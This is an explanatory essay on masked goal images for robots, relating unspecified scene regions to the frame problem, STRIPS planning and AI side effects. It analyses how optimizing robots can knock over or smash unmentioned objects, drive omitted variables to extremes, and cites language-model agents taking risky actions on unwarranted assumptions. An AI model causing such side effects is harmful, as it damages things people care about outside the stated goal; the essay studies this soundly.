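# Masked and Partial Goal Images: What a Robot Should Do With the Parts of a Scene Left Unspecified

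## Masked goal images and the frame problem

A goal image shows how a scene should look when a robot has finished its task. For example, a user can photograph a table laid the way they like it and give the robot the photograph instead of coordinates or written instructions. Often only part of the image matters, or only part of it exists. A *goal mask* can then mark each part of the image with a 1 if it specifies the goal and a 0 if it does not. The robot still has to leave the parts marked 0 in some state, but the image and mask do not determine whether it may change them freely, should leave them alone, or should work out what the user would like there.

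In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, working on logic in artificial intelligence, described a problem closely related to this question. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change without listing it all. Writers on AI safety have since connected it to *side effects*, which are changes a robot causes that were not part of its goal, whether harmful, harmless or welcome. The two are related, but less closely than some of these writers suggest, and a planning program from 1970 shows where the connection fails.

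### Pictures as goals

A robot usually acts on a goal image through a *goal-conditioned policy*, a learned controller that chooses each action based on the current observation and a goal. The policy is written π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and goal g. One trained network can perform many tasks, because a new goal image is enough to change the task. Some policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and others learn from a *reward*, a number that scores how well the robot is doing. With a goal image, the reward typically grows as the camera view becomes more like the image, and a masked reward counts only the parts marked 1. Other robots plan with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, and choose the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

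*Flow as Flow* (2026) is a recent example of using a photograph as an instruction. Its robot moves objects until they match an image of the organized scene, which someone captures in advance. The method also assumes that the robot's hand is visible in both the starting image and the goal image, which makes sense because it begins by generating a path for the hand. But a photograph includes far more than the goal. A picture of a laid table shows where the plates and forks belong, along with incidental details such as the afternoon light, the shadow of a chair and the position of the robot's arm. A mask marks the parts of the image that the person intends as the goal, so the robot doesn't have to reproduce the rest.

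Suppose a scene has n parts, which may be pixels, objects or entries in a latent code (a list of learned numbers that stands in for an image). Write s_i for the state of part i, g_i for its state in the goal image, and m_i for its mask value. The final states that agree with the masked goal are then

$$G = \{\, s : s_i = g_i \ \text{for every } i \text{ with } m_i = 1 \,\}.$$

If the mask is 1 everywhere, G contains a single state. Each 0 makes G larger, and it grows quickly. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a scene and the goal fixes one of them, 2^49 combinations remain, or roughly 563 trillion, though many will be physically impossible. The mask determines which states are in G but doesn't rank them.

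A region can end up unspecified in several ways, some of which are better evidence than others of what the user wants. A user may mask it on purpose, which shows that she considered it, though she may have meant "do as you like there" or only "I can't tell you how that part will look". Software may crop it, perhaps to fit the square input a network expects, in which case probably nobody considered it. Another object may hide it, as when a cereal box in the goal photograph stands in front of the sugar bowl. Or it may lie out of view, like the floor when the camera points at the tabletop.

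What the robot can see while it works also matters. A vase that the user masked in the goal image is usually still visible to the live camera, so the robot can at least detect that the vase has moved. If the live camera misses that region too, the robot can knock something onto the floor and have no record of the change.

Much current work uses the word "mask" in a different sense, for an image that marks the target object. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the mask is a black-and-white image whose white pixels show where the target object is now. The system makes a new mask from the camera view at every time step and adds it to the camera image as an extra channel. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose policy takes camera views, joint positions, a short instruction and a target mask. The policy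 needs only one mask, from the initial frame, each time it starts on an object. The term "goal image" also has another use. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) compares mask goals with image goals, but its image goal is a generic picture of the target object and doesn't show a desired scene.

Masks of this sort show *which object to act on*. A 0 over the vase means that the vase is not the target, but does not specify whether the vase may move. A goal mask, by contrast, applies to an image of the desired result, and its zeros mark the parts of that image that are not part of the goal.

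### Three readings, a cup and a vase

On the *don't-care reading*, every final state of the unspecified region is equally acceptable. On the *leave-unchanged reading*, the region should end as it began, or as it would have been without the robot. On the *inferred reading*, the robot is uncertain what the user wants there and must estimate it from evidence or ask.

A simple example is enough to distinguish them. A cup and a vase stand on a line along a table, with the cup 10 cm from one end and the vase 25 cm from the same end. The goal image shows the cup at 40 cm, and a mask covers everything else. The robot has two plans.

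The robot can push the cup to 40 cm in 4 steps. If the cup and vase touch when their centres are 5 cm apart, the cup meets the vase on reaching 20 cm and pushes it ahead to 45 cm. The robot can instead lift the cup over the vase and set it down on the far side, which takes 7 steps and leaves the vase at 25 cm.

Both final states lie in G, and both match the goal image perfectly in the part marked 1. Pushing takes three fewer steps than lifting but moves the vase 20 cm. If every state of the vase is equally acceptable, pushing is better because it is shorter. If the vase should stay put, lifting is better, provided that avoiding a 20 cm disturbance matters more than saving three steps. If the user's wishes are uncertain, the better plan depends on facts outside the image, such as whether the vase holds freshly arranged flowers or is one of a dozen things waiting to go back in a cupboard.

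In a variant, the vase stands at 40 cm, where the cup should go. Every successful plan must therefore shift the vase by at least 5 cm, and a strict order to leave it alone would make the task impossible. The vase also starts inside the specified patch, where the goal image shows a cup and no vase. The goal therefore requires the vase to end up outside the patch but leaves open where. The user may have forgotten the vase, taken the photograph before anyone put it there, or assumed that any sensible helper would find a place for it.

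### Why non-change is expensive to state

McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to reason about actions in mathematical logic, where a statement holds only if it follows from what someone has written down. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difficulty with two rules: after you paint an object, it has the new colour, and after you move an object, it has the new position. If you paint a red object blue in a house and then move it to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. The two rules establish only its position. They don't rule out the possibility that moving an object changes its colour, so it doesn't follow that the object is still blue.

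The obvious repair is to state what each action leaves unchanged. Moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call such statements *frame axioms*. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. With 20 actions and 50 properties, for example, there are 1,000 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, 40 of those pairs describe changes, and each of the other 960 needs a frame axiom. Adding a spoon to the scene can require up to 20 more axioms for its position.

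One would like to write a single default rule (the "common sense law of inertia") that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. A reasoner using the default must withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up, for instance when somebody moves an object into a pot of paint and its colour changes. Researchers developed non-monotonic logics to allow this, with considerable difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as now "more-or-less solved".

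A planner called STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, had a simpler way around the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described it in a technical note while they were still building it, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented it at a conference the next year. They designed it for robots that navigate and push objects. The program describes the world as a set of logical statements, such as AT(cup, 10). Each action has an *operator*, which gives its name, the preconditions under which it is possible, and its effects. The effects are divided into a *delete list* of statements that the action may make false and an *add list* of statements that it makes true. To compute the world after an action, the program copies the old description, removes the statements covered by the delete list and adds those in the add list, leaving the rest unchanged.

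So every fact that the operator does not mention persists. Green's earlier logic-based system needed an explicit axiom that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and after each move it might have had to prove again that a given box had not moved. With STRIPS, the designer of a 20-action world writes 20 short pairs of lists, and one convention replaces the 960 statements of non-change. STRIPS updates the facts outside the logic, by what Nilsson and Fikes call an "extra-logical mechanism", so monotonicity does not prevent it from removing facts that are no longer true.

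The convention works only if whoever wrote the operator listed everything that changes. Nilsson and Fikes addressed one case in which a delete list may be incomplete. The program might derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other. If the robot then moves one of them, the derived statement must also be deleted, but it may be impossible to name every such statement on a delete list. They therefore linked each derived statement to the basic ones that support it, so that it is deleted when they are.

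### What will stay the same and what should

Persistence is about predicting what will stay the same when the robot acts. Whether something should stay the same, such as a vase the robot shoves aside, is a matter of preference, in this case the owner's. STRIPS illustrates the difference because it puts predictions in the operators and preferences in the goal.

A STRIPS goal is a logical formula, and a description of the world satisfies it when a theorem prover can derive the formula from the description. Nilsson and Fikes give the example of pushing a box to place b, which they write as ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), meaning that some object u is a box and is at b. Any box will do, and the other boxes may be anywhere. The goal is the logical equivalent of a masked goal image, with the formula corresponding to the part marked 1 and every fact it omits corresponding to a 0.

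For example, a planner might have the goal AT(cup, 40) in a world where AT(cup, 10) and AT(vase, 25) are true. It can lift the cup or push it. The designer may have listed all the effects of the push, or carelessly listed only its effect on the cup.

| Operator | Deletes | Adds | Predicted vase | Actual vase | Goal satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup over | AT(cup, 10) | AT(cup, 40) | 25 cm | 25 cm | Yes |
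| Push the cup (careless) | AT(cup, 10) | AT(cup, 40) | 25 cm | 45 cm | Yes |
| Push the cup (complete) | AT(cup, 10), AT(vase, 25) | AT(cup, 40), AT(vase, 45) | 45 cm | 45 cm | Yes |

Given the complete description, the planner correctly predicts that the vase will end at 45 cm. The plan passes anyway, because AT(cup, 40) is provable in that world and the goal contains nothing else. The search does not protect the vase either. STRIPS finds "differences" between the present world and the goal, roughly the clauses that remain when an attempted proof fails, and then looks for operators that reduce them. The vase's position never appears as a difference, since no statement about the vase would help to prove where the cup is. Any search that prefers fewer steps will return the push, which takes 4 steps rather than 7. So a planner can fully solve the frame problem for this small world and still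 treat the facts its goal leaves unspecified as don't-cares.

Someone who wants the vase left alone has to specify that, either by adding AT(vase, 25) to the goal or by penalizing the planner for every fact it changes. Both methods add information about what she values, which even an accurate set of operators does not contain.

Conversely, a robot can have the right preference and still fail because its prediction is wrong. Suppose a robot has strict orders to disturb nothing but has only the careless description of pushing. It would predict that the vase stays at 25 cm, judge the push to be both short and harmless, and shove the vase 20 cm along the table.

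The law of inertia can even encourage this mistake. Computing every consequence of an action takes time, so most symbolic programs use some version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia, following Drew McDermott, calls the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates only the parts of the description that represent things that have changed. In the Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. If a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon moves too, but the robot ignores that possibility because its goal did not directly involve a spoon. This strategy is sensible for making tea but bad for avoiding side effects, because a side effect is by definition a change outside the goal.

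Learned predictors don't use hand-written frame axioms, but they can still make the errors those axioms were meant to prevent. *ProRAC* (2025) used language models to track how a described situation changes after each action. The models sometimes changed the states of objects unrelated to the action. At other times they failed to update an object that the action affected, or caught its direct effects and missed the indirect ones. The paper connects these errors to the frame problem and to the related *ramification problem*, which concerns indirect effects. The tasks involved text rather than robot control, so the results are weak evidence of how often a robot's world model would make similar errors. For a robot, missing a change can be more dangerous than predicting a false one. If the model wrongly predicts that the vase will move as the cup passes overhead, the planner may reject a harmless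 plan. If it predicts that the vase will stay at 25 cm while the cup slides through that spot, the planner will choose a harmful plan.

### How close the link to side effects is

The cup and vase example has a well-known precursor in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. The robot probably knocks over a vase of water in its path, because the reward covers only the box. The paper argues that an objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference about all the others. The designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The frame problem comes up only in a footnote to this passage, which offers the intuition that it seems related to the problem of side effects.

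Over the next eight years, other papers linked side effects to the frame problem more strongly than the footnote's "seems related". *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also calls the two problems "related", but explains that the frame problem is the challenge of specifying all the ways in which an action does not change the environment, and that the side effects problem poses "the same challenge" for everything the agent should not affect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) says that avoiding side effects "poses a version of" the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalize every bad one explicitly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) notes that users often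 fail to mention the elements of the environment "that ought not to be changed", and calls this, in brackets, "the classic frame problem".

Unwanted side effects are distinct from the frame problem, because solving the technical frame problem would not by itself prevent them. A planner with STRIPS bookkeeping and complete operators can still break the vase. The word "ought" in the sentence by Anwar and colleagues reflects this difference, since a frame axiom specifies what moving an object does to its colour but not whether anybody would mind. The same passage cites a 2023 study by Ruan and colleagues, in which language-model agents of that time filled gaps in their instructions with unwarranted assumptions and took risky actions as a result. An agent can do this even when it predicts the consequences of its actions correctly.

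The comparison works well as an analogy, though, and the arithmetic supports the shared burden that Krakovna and colleagues describe. Because preferences attach to outcomes rather than actions, a user who sets a goal for one fact in the 50-fact world would have to state only whether each of the other 49 may change, instead of writing a thousand statements. But the answers vary with the task. The vase should stay where it is while the robot fetches a cup, but should be moved when the robot clears the table. Across 20 tasks the total comes to 980 statements, with tasks taking the place of the actions in the frame axioms. Many entries would repeat, since, as Amodei and colleagues note, knocking over furniture is probably bad for a wide variety of tasks. The same kind of regularity made a default attractive in the first place.

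Both defaults also depend on how one describes the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts how the philosopher Jerry Fodor used an invented property to make this point against the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on, so flipping one switch changes a property of every particle in the universe, and the assumption is no longer true. Amodei and colleagues raise a practical version of the problem when they consider penalizing change, noting that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. With goal images, "leave the rest alone" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen what the rest consists of. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel in the masked region while every object stays where it was, whereas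 turning a full bottle of pills around to hide the warning label changes hardly any pixels.

The analogy breaks down over what justifies each default and what can correct it. Inertia rests on the observation that most things do not change when somebody acts. The case for leaving things alone rests on what people want. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disrupt a status quo that "may reflect human preferences". That is plausible for a vase someone set in the middle of a table, but much less so for the dirty plates around it.

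The two defaults also handle exceptions differently. When the vase stands at 40 cm, on the target spot, the designer overrides the prediction default by listing the vase's new position among the effects, and every other fact persists as before. A default in favour of leaving the vase alone still matters even when the vase has to move, because the robot must consider how far the vase goes, where it ends up, and whether placing the cup is worth the disturbance. A robot that wrongly predicts the vase will stay at 25 cm can discover the error by looking at the table afterwards. If it wrongly assumes that nobody minds the vase being at 45 cm, the correction has to come from the owner or from some evidence of what she wants.

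## The view that unspecified regions are free to change

Under the don't-care reading, a robot that pushes the cup and leaves the vase at 45 cm has made no mistake. Although this sounds careless if the vase holds freshly arranged flowers, it sounds more sensible once one works out what the robot would have to do without a mask.

### What a mask is for

Suppose the vase happened to stand at 70 cm when the user took the goal photograph last week, but nobody wants it there now. A robot that tries to match the whole photograph will still carry the vase 45 cm down the table, which is a larger disturbance than the 20 cm push. Most photographs contain accidental details like this. *RT-Sketch* (2024), an earlier project on robots that follow hand-drawn sketches, described goal images as "over-specified" compared with sketches and hypothesized that a policy following a sketch would cope better with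 distracting objects that the sketch leaves out. A mask similarly lets the user keep the photograph but leave the accidental details unspecified.

Many tasks also require the robot to move objects the user never mentioned, such as a vase standing where the cup should go, or jars blocking the one at the back of a cupboard. If the robot may put these objects anywhere, it can choose whatever arrangement is convenient.

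Treating a 0 as permission to change also lets a user express more. If she wants the vase to stay at 25 cm, she can already show it there in the goal image and mark it 1. If a 0 also meant "leave this where it is", she would have no way to say that she doesn't mind where the vase ends up.

This argument holds only when somebody chose the mask value of 0, so the don't-care reading is most plausible for masks that a user draws deliberately and least plausible for regions that are missing by accident.

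### The masked distance

A robot can turn this reading into a score by measuring how far the scene is from the goal image and skipping the masked parts:

$$D_m(s, g) = \sum_i m_i \,(s_i - g_i)^2.$$

Each part contributes its squared error if its mask value is 1 and nothing if it is 0. With the cup marked 1, the vase marked 0 and last week's photograph as the goal, the two plans score as follows:

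$$\text{push: } 1\cdot(40-40)^2 + 0\cdot(45-70)^2 = 0$$

$$\text{lift: } 1\cdot(40-40)^2 + 0\cdot(25-70)^2 = 0$$

Without the mask, pushing would score 625 and lifting 2,025, so the robot would choose to push only because that moves the vase towards last week's position. With the mask, the plans tie. Planners usually break ties in favour of shorter plans, for example by adding a penalty λ for each step. The penalty is then 4λ for pushing and 7λ for lifting, so the robot pushes for any positive λ.

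A very small weight on the vase would reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the goal image showed the vase at its present 25 cm and the user could enter fractions in the mask. With λ = 1 and a weight of 0.01 on the vase, the total would be 0.01 × 400 + 4 = 8 for pushing and still 7 for lifting, so the robot would lift. Its choice to push is therefore little evidence of how much the vase matters compared with the cup. It pushes because the vase has a weight of exactly zero, so even the smallest advantage of pushing outweighs moving the vase.

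Some current reward functions have the same structure. In the pick-up experiment in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated arm had to lift a target object 30 cm above a table that held two to four other objects. The reward had terms for approaching, touching and lifting the target, and a fixed penalty at every step. It had no term for the other objects, so knocking one over to save a step would raise the total reward. Planners with a world model can also apply the masked distance to latent codes, although an entry in a latent code need not correspond to any one object.

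### Filling in the masked entries

A learned controller usually expects a goal with a fixed number of entries, so the designer has to put something in the masked ones. Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018), in *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning*, filled them with whatever the robot was observing at that moment. Their masked goal at step t is

$$g^m_t = g \odot m + o_t \odot (1 - m),$$

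where o_t holds the current observed values of the goal coordinates and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

For example, suppose a block's goal position is (30, 20, 15), giving its distance along the table, its depth and its height in centimetres. The block is now at (10, 20, 0). If the mask is (1, 1, 0), so that height is unspecified, the masked goal is (30, 20, 0), and the block's position differs from it only in the first coordinate. Later the robot moves the block to (30, 20, 4). The masked goal is now (30, 20, 4), which the block matches exactly, so the robot gets the reward. Under the original goal, the block would still be 11 cm too low.

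The masked entry always counts as achieved because its target moves with the block. Subtracting the masked goal from the observation gives m ⊙ (o_t − g), and the squares of those entries sum to the masked distance. The formula therefore matches the don't-care reading exactly, although at any one moment it looks like an instruction to stay put. It would become such an instruction if the designer filled the masked entries once, from the starting observation, and kept them fixed. The target height would then stay at 0, and the block held at 4 cm would count as 4 cm off.

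Eppe and colleagues used the masks to make training easier by having their simulated robot practise on partly masked goals that it had a moderate chance of reaching. They tested the method on pushing a block across a table and on placing a block in the air above the table. The robot learned with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that learns continuous movements by trial and error. They ran it with and without hindsight relabelling, which trains on a past attempt as if the state it reached had been the goal. The entries below show roughly how many epochs, or rounds of training, the median run needed to converge.

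| Task and learning method | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place, DDPG | No success in 300 epochs | 170 epochs |
| Pick-and-place, DDPG with hindsight relabelling | Median run failed | 20 epochs |
| Pushing, DDPG | 110 epochs | 70 epochs |
| Pushing, DDPG with hindsight relabelling | Slightly better | Slightly worse |

The gain on pick-and-place is large, but the comparison somewhat favours masking because Eppe and colleagues first searched for the best masking settings for each task. They ran each configuration at least five times.

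They report in a footnote that they also tried filling the masked goal entries and the matching observation entries with zeros, and that this worked less well. They give no figures or explanation. The difference between goal and observation is zero either way, so the reward cannot explain the worse result. A plausible reason is that zeroing the observation hides the block's actual height from the controller, which needs that height to grasp the block. Zero is also a real coordinate in this example, the height of the tabletop.

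These results show that ignoring some coordinates can help a robot learn. The scene contained only one block, and every masked coordinate belonged to it, so the results don't show whether it is safe to ignore other objects.

### When the goal image shows too much

More recent work gives some evidence on whether unwanted detail in a goal image hurts. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on 550 human demonstrations of pushing blocks. The operator moved a block to a chosen place in 200 demonstrations (displacement), pushed two blocks together in another 200 (grouping), and separated a block from a cluster in the remaining 150 (singulation). To give the robot a task, a user names one of these skills and clicks two points on the camera image. For displacement, the points are the block and its destination.

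They compared this policy with one that received a goal image instead of the name and points. A person made each goal image by carrying out the task and photographing the result. A human evaluator judged whether each trial succeeded.

| Scene | Trials per policy | Two points | Goal image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, 1 object | 20 | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| Displacement, 3 objects | 10 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
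| Displacement, 5 objects | 10 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Grouping, 2 objects | 20 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Grouping, 3 objects | 10 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Grouping, 5 objects | 10 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Singulation, 1 cluster | 20 | 65% | 30% | 35 |
| Singulation, 2 clusters | 10 | 50% | 40% | 10 |

The two-point policy did better in every scene. For the cluttered scenes, Bui and colleagues hypothesize that the person making the goal image may accidentally shift neighbouring blocks, and that the policy then responds to those shifts at the expense of the main task. If they are right, this is good evidence for masking those blocks.

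The results support the hypothesis only weakly. If accidental shifts were the main problem, the gap between the two policies should be small when there are no neighbours and grow as they are added. But the gap was already 25 points for displacement with a single block, when there was nothing else to shift. Averaged over tasks, it was about 23 points in the uncluttered scenes and 24 in the cluttered ones. Clutter lowered both policies' success rates by about the same amount, from 73% to 62% for the two-point policy and from 50% to 38% for the goal-image policy. Only grouping shows the predicted pattern clearly. For singulation, the goal-image policy did slightly better with more blocks. With ten trials, one success more or less changes a rate by 10 points, so none of these differences between scenes is reliable by itself.

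The prompt also names the skill and points to the block to push, an advantage unrelated to neighbours. A policy with a goal image must infer both from the picture. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of help can matter a good deal. A simulated policy succeeded on 36.2% of tasks when given the true final image, and on 50.1% when also given a written instruction.

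Chatterjee and colleagues' main experiment bears more directly on accidental shifts. They gave robot policies goal images from up to nine image generators, scored the images for 15 kinds of error, and measured how well each score correlated with the policies' success. Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.95 for choosing the right object and the right final state, but only 0.17 to 0.57 for moving objects that the instruction did not mention. Their own generator gave the best results on one benchmark, although they acknowledge that it can disturb nearby objects more than a generator that edits little.

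That counts against the idea that shifted neighbours are a major cause of failure, but it doesn't rule it out. The paper compares a handful of generators, and their average error rates may hide the few images in which a shift caused failure. It also gives the strength of each correlation but not its direction. Irrelevant changes in colour did correlate fairly strongly with success (0.59 to 0.87). A direct test would be to return the neighbours to their starting positions before taking the goal photograph and check whether the gap in Bui and colleagues' cluttered scenes shrinks.

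### What happens to variables the objective omits

The main objection to the don't-care reading concerns what else the robot changes while completing the task. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. A masked goal fits this description, with k parts marked 1 and the other n − k left out.

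*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the claim. In its model, a person always prefers more of each of L attributes of the world. A robot's objective rises with each of J of these attributes and does not depend on the rest. All L attributes draw on one limited budget, each has a minimum value, and the robot keeps optimizing until its objective is as high as possible.

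Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in its objective. Its score would go up, so it would not have finished optimizing.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person values their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each attribute is 5, the limit is reached and the total is 20. Suppose the system counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0. It maximizes its score by raising those two to about 7.1 each and letting diversity and well-being drop to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total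 falls from 20 to 14.1.

A further theorem assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, for any level of utility, however low, the robot will end at or below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

These theorems don't apply directly to the masked distance. Their objective always rewards having more of something, but the masked distance reaches its best value once the cup is at 40 cm. The cup and the vase also don't share a resource in the relevant sense, since the cup's position isn't a quantity that breaking the vase could supply more of. And a weight of zero doesn't reward moving the vase. It only means that the objective doesn't penalize the movement if something else causes it.

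Aiming for an ordinary value is not completely safe, however. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum that replies to Russell's claim, considers an AI that tries to keep a quantity v at 15 by maximizing −(v − 15)². If events are partly random, its expected score is

$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (E(v) - 15)^2.$$

Even when the average is right, the AI can still gain by reducing the variance, and that may require unusual control over its surroundings. Suppose the vase ends up touching the cup, with a one in ten chance that someone will bump the vase and move the cup 5 cm. The expected squared error is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 cm², which the robot can reduce to zero by taking the vase to the far end of the room. It has a reason to do this only if its score depends on where the cup is later, and not if it receives its final score on putting the cup down.

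### Testing the reply on the vase

A defender of the don't-care reading can reply that leaving a variable out causes serious harm only when the variable matters to someone, the task affects it, and the robot optimizes strongly. For most things in a room, at least one of these conditions holds weakly or not at all. Nobody minds which way a teaspoon points, and moving a cup doesn't affect the books across the room.

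A weight of zero is harmless if the vase's owner doesn't mind where it stands. It is also harmless if she does mind but the vase stands well behind the line along which the cup slides, because the push never touches it. This reply fails in the original example because the vase's position matters to her and the vase is in the way.

The condition about strong optimization does not protect this view, because even very weak optimization can cause damage. A robot that compares only two plans will choose the push to save three steps. Stronger optimization can make the damage worse. Suppose there is also a hard shove that gets the cup to 40 cm in 3 steps and sends the vase off the end of the table.

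| Plan | Steps | Final position of the cup | Final position of the vase | Masked distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 7 | 40 cm | 25 cm | 0 |
| Push | 4 | 40 cm | 45 cm | 0 |
| Hard shove | 3 | 40 cm | On the floor | 0 |

A robot that considers only the first two rows moves the vase 20 cm. One that searches more widely finds the shove and breaks the vase to save one more step. This is close to what Russell described, except that the vase goes to an extreme because that happens to be quicker in this layout. In another layout, the quickest plan might leave it untouched. A policy that learned by imitation may not search for shortcuts, and it may lift the cup over because the people it learned from did.

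In a crowded scene, a robot can move unspecified objects just by touching them, so it is also unsafe to assume that a task rarely affects its surroundings. When Bui and colleagues looked at why their robot failed to separate blocks from a cluster, the most common cause was that the gripper clipped a neighbouring block and pushed it along too, even though this did nothing to help the task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have a result that is more favorable to masks. Suppose the objective includes the attributes that matter most to the person in the present state, relative to how much of the budget they use. Then, under some smoothness conditions, any small enough change that improves the objective also leaves her better off, even though the objective omits the other attributes. This seems to justify marking the important parts with a 1 and letting the robot change the rest freely.

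But the theorem also requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that no other possible outcome does at least as well on the objective while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. If steps aren't penalized, the push is not efficient, because lifting puts the cup in the same place and leaves the vase at 25 cm. The guarantee therefore covers only robots that already avoid needless disturbance, and the don't-care reading gives a robot no reason to avoid it.

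## The view that unspecified regions should stay as they are

On the leave-unchanged reading, the robot should lift the cup to 40 cm and leave the vase at 25 cm, because the user said nothing about the vase.

The best-known argument for this view, from Amodei and colleagues, is that the room as the robot finds it may already reflect what people want. The vase's owner put it at 25 cm, or has at least put up with it there. That is some evidence of what she wants, even if whoever drew the mask never thought about the vase or software cropped it out of the photograph. The argument therefore works for accidental gaps in a goal image, where the don't-care reading is weakest.

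Wrongly leaving something alone is also easier to correct than wrongly changing it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats specifying an objective as a game with several rounds, in which designers state an objective, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct what they got wrong. If a robot wrongly leaves the vase alone, its owner can ask it to move the vase in the next round. If it wrongly breaks the vase, correcting the objective won't restore it.

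### The "do no harm" test

In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) counted leaving things alone as part of success. They proposed a common way to evaluate robots that bring a room into a specified state, which a user may give as an image. The main score is the percentage of task objects that end up where they should. But they argued that a robot that gets those objects right "at the cost of making a mess of the rest of the scene" has not succeeded, because a useful robot must understand which interactions it should attempt.

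Under their proposal, a robot must therefore pass a yes-or-no "do no harm" test to score above zero. In the test's simple form, the robot fails if any object outside the task has moved by more than a threshold amount. One measure they suggest is *intersection over union*, the volume shared by the object's starting and final positions divided by the total volume the two positions cover. It is 1 if the object has not moved and 0 if the positions don't overlap.

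Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the vase is a box 5 cm wide. If an object of width w slides sideways by d, the measure is (w − d)/(w + d), which stays at or above 0.5 until d exceeds a third of w. The vase may slide about 1.7 cm, so lifting the cup passes, but pushing it fails because the push moves the vase 20 cm. A tray 60 cm wide could slide that far and still pass. A designer who wants the same tolerance for every object would have to measure distance instead.

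Batra and colleagues also let the designer refine the test by setting a separate rule for each object, because it may not matter if some of them move. Another option is to limit the forces on an object, which would catch a robot that hits the vase without moving it. The simple test applies the leave-unchanged reading of a mask to everything outside the task, whereas a refined test can apply the don't-care reading to some objects, though someone still has to decide which ones. Because the test only evaluates finished attempts, the robot needs a further rule for choosing its actions.

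### Filling the mask from the starting observation

A small change to the masked goal supplies such a rule. Suppose the designer fills the masked entries from the starting observation o_0, instead of the current observation o_t, and keeps them fixed:

$$g^m = g \odot m + o_0 \odot (1 - m).$$

Since every m_i is either 0 or 1, the squared distance between the current observation and this goal splits into two sums:

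$$\sum_i (o_{t,i} - g^m_i)^2 = \sum_i m_i\,(o_{t,i} - g_i)^2 + \sum_i (1 - m_i)\,(o_{t,i} - o_{0,i})^2.$$

The first sum is the masked distance. The second measures how far the unspecified parts are from where they began, and it would always be zero if o_t filled the mask. A 0 in the mask therefore means "free" when the fill is o_t and "leave unchanged" when the fill is the initial image. This result is derived, not experimental, and a trained policy might respond to the new goal differently from a planner that minimizes the distance.

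With a cost of 1 per step, pushing now scores 400 + 4 = 404 and lifting scores 7, so the robot lifts. But the fill also makes an error in the vase's position count as much as an equal error in the cup's, which the user may not have intended. A separate price for moving the vase makes the trade-off explicit. If each step costs 1 and each centimetre between the vase's starting and final positions costs b, then

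$$\text{push: } 4 + 20b, \qquad \text{lift: } 7.$$

Lifting is the better choice when 4 + 20b exceeds 7, which happens when b is greater than 0.15. At b = 0.15, one extra step counts as much as about 6.7 cm of movement. If lifting took 30 steps, b would have to exceed 1.3.

But the distance an object moves is a poor guide to whether it breaks. If the 3-step hard shove leaves the vase on the floor, 50 cm from where it started, the steps plus penalty come to 3 + 50b, which is less than the total for either alternative whenever b is below about 0.033. A robot with b = 0.02 would smash the vase to save one step, because the penalty for smashing it is only two and a half times the penalty for sliding it 20 cm.

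### Why pixels are a poor measure

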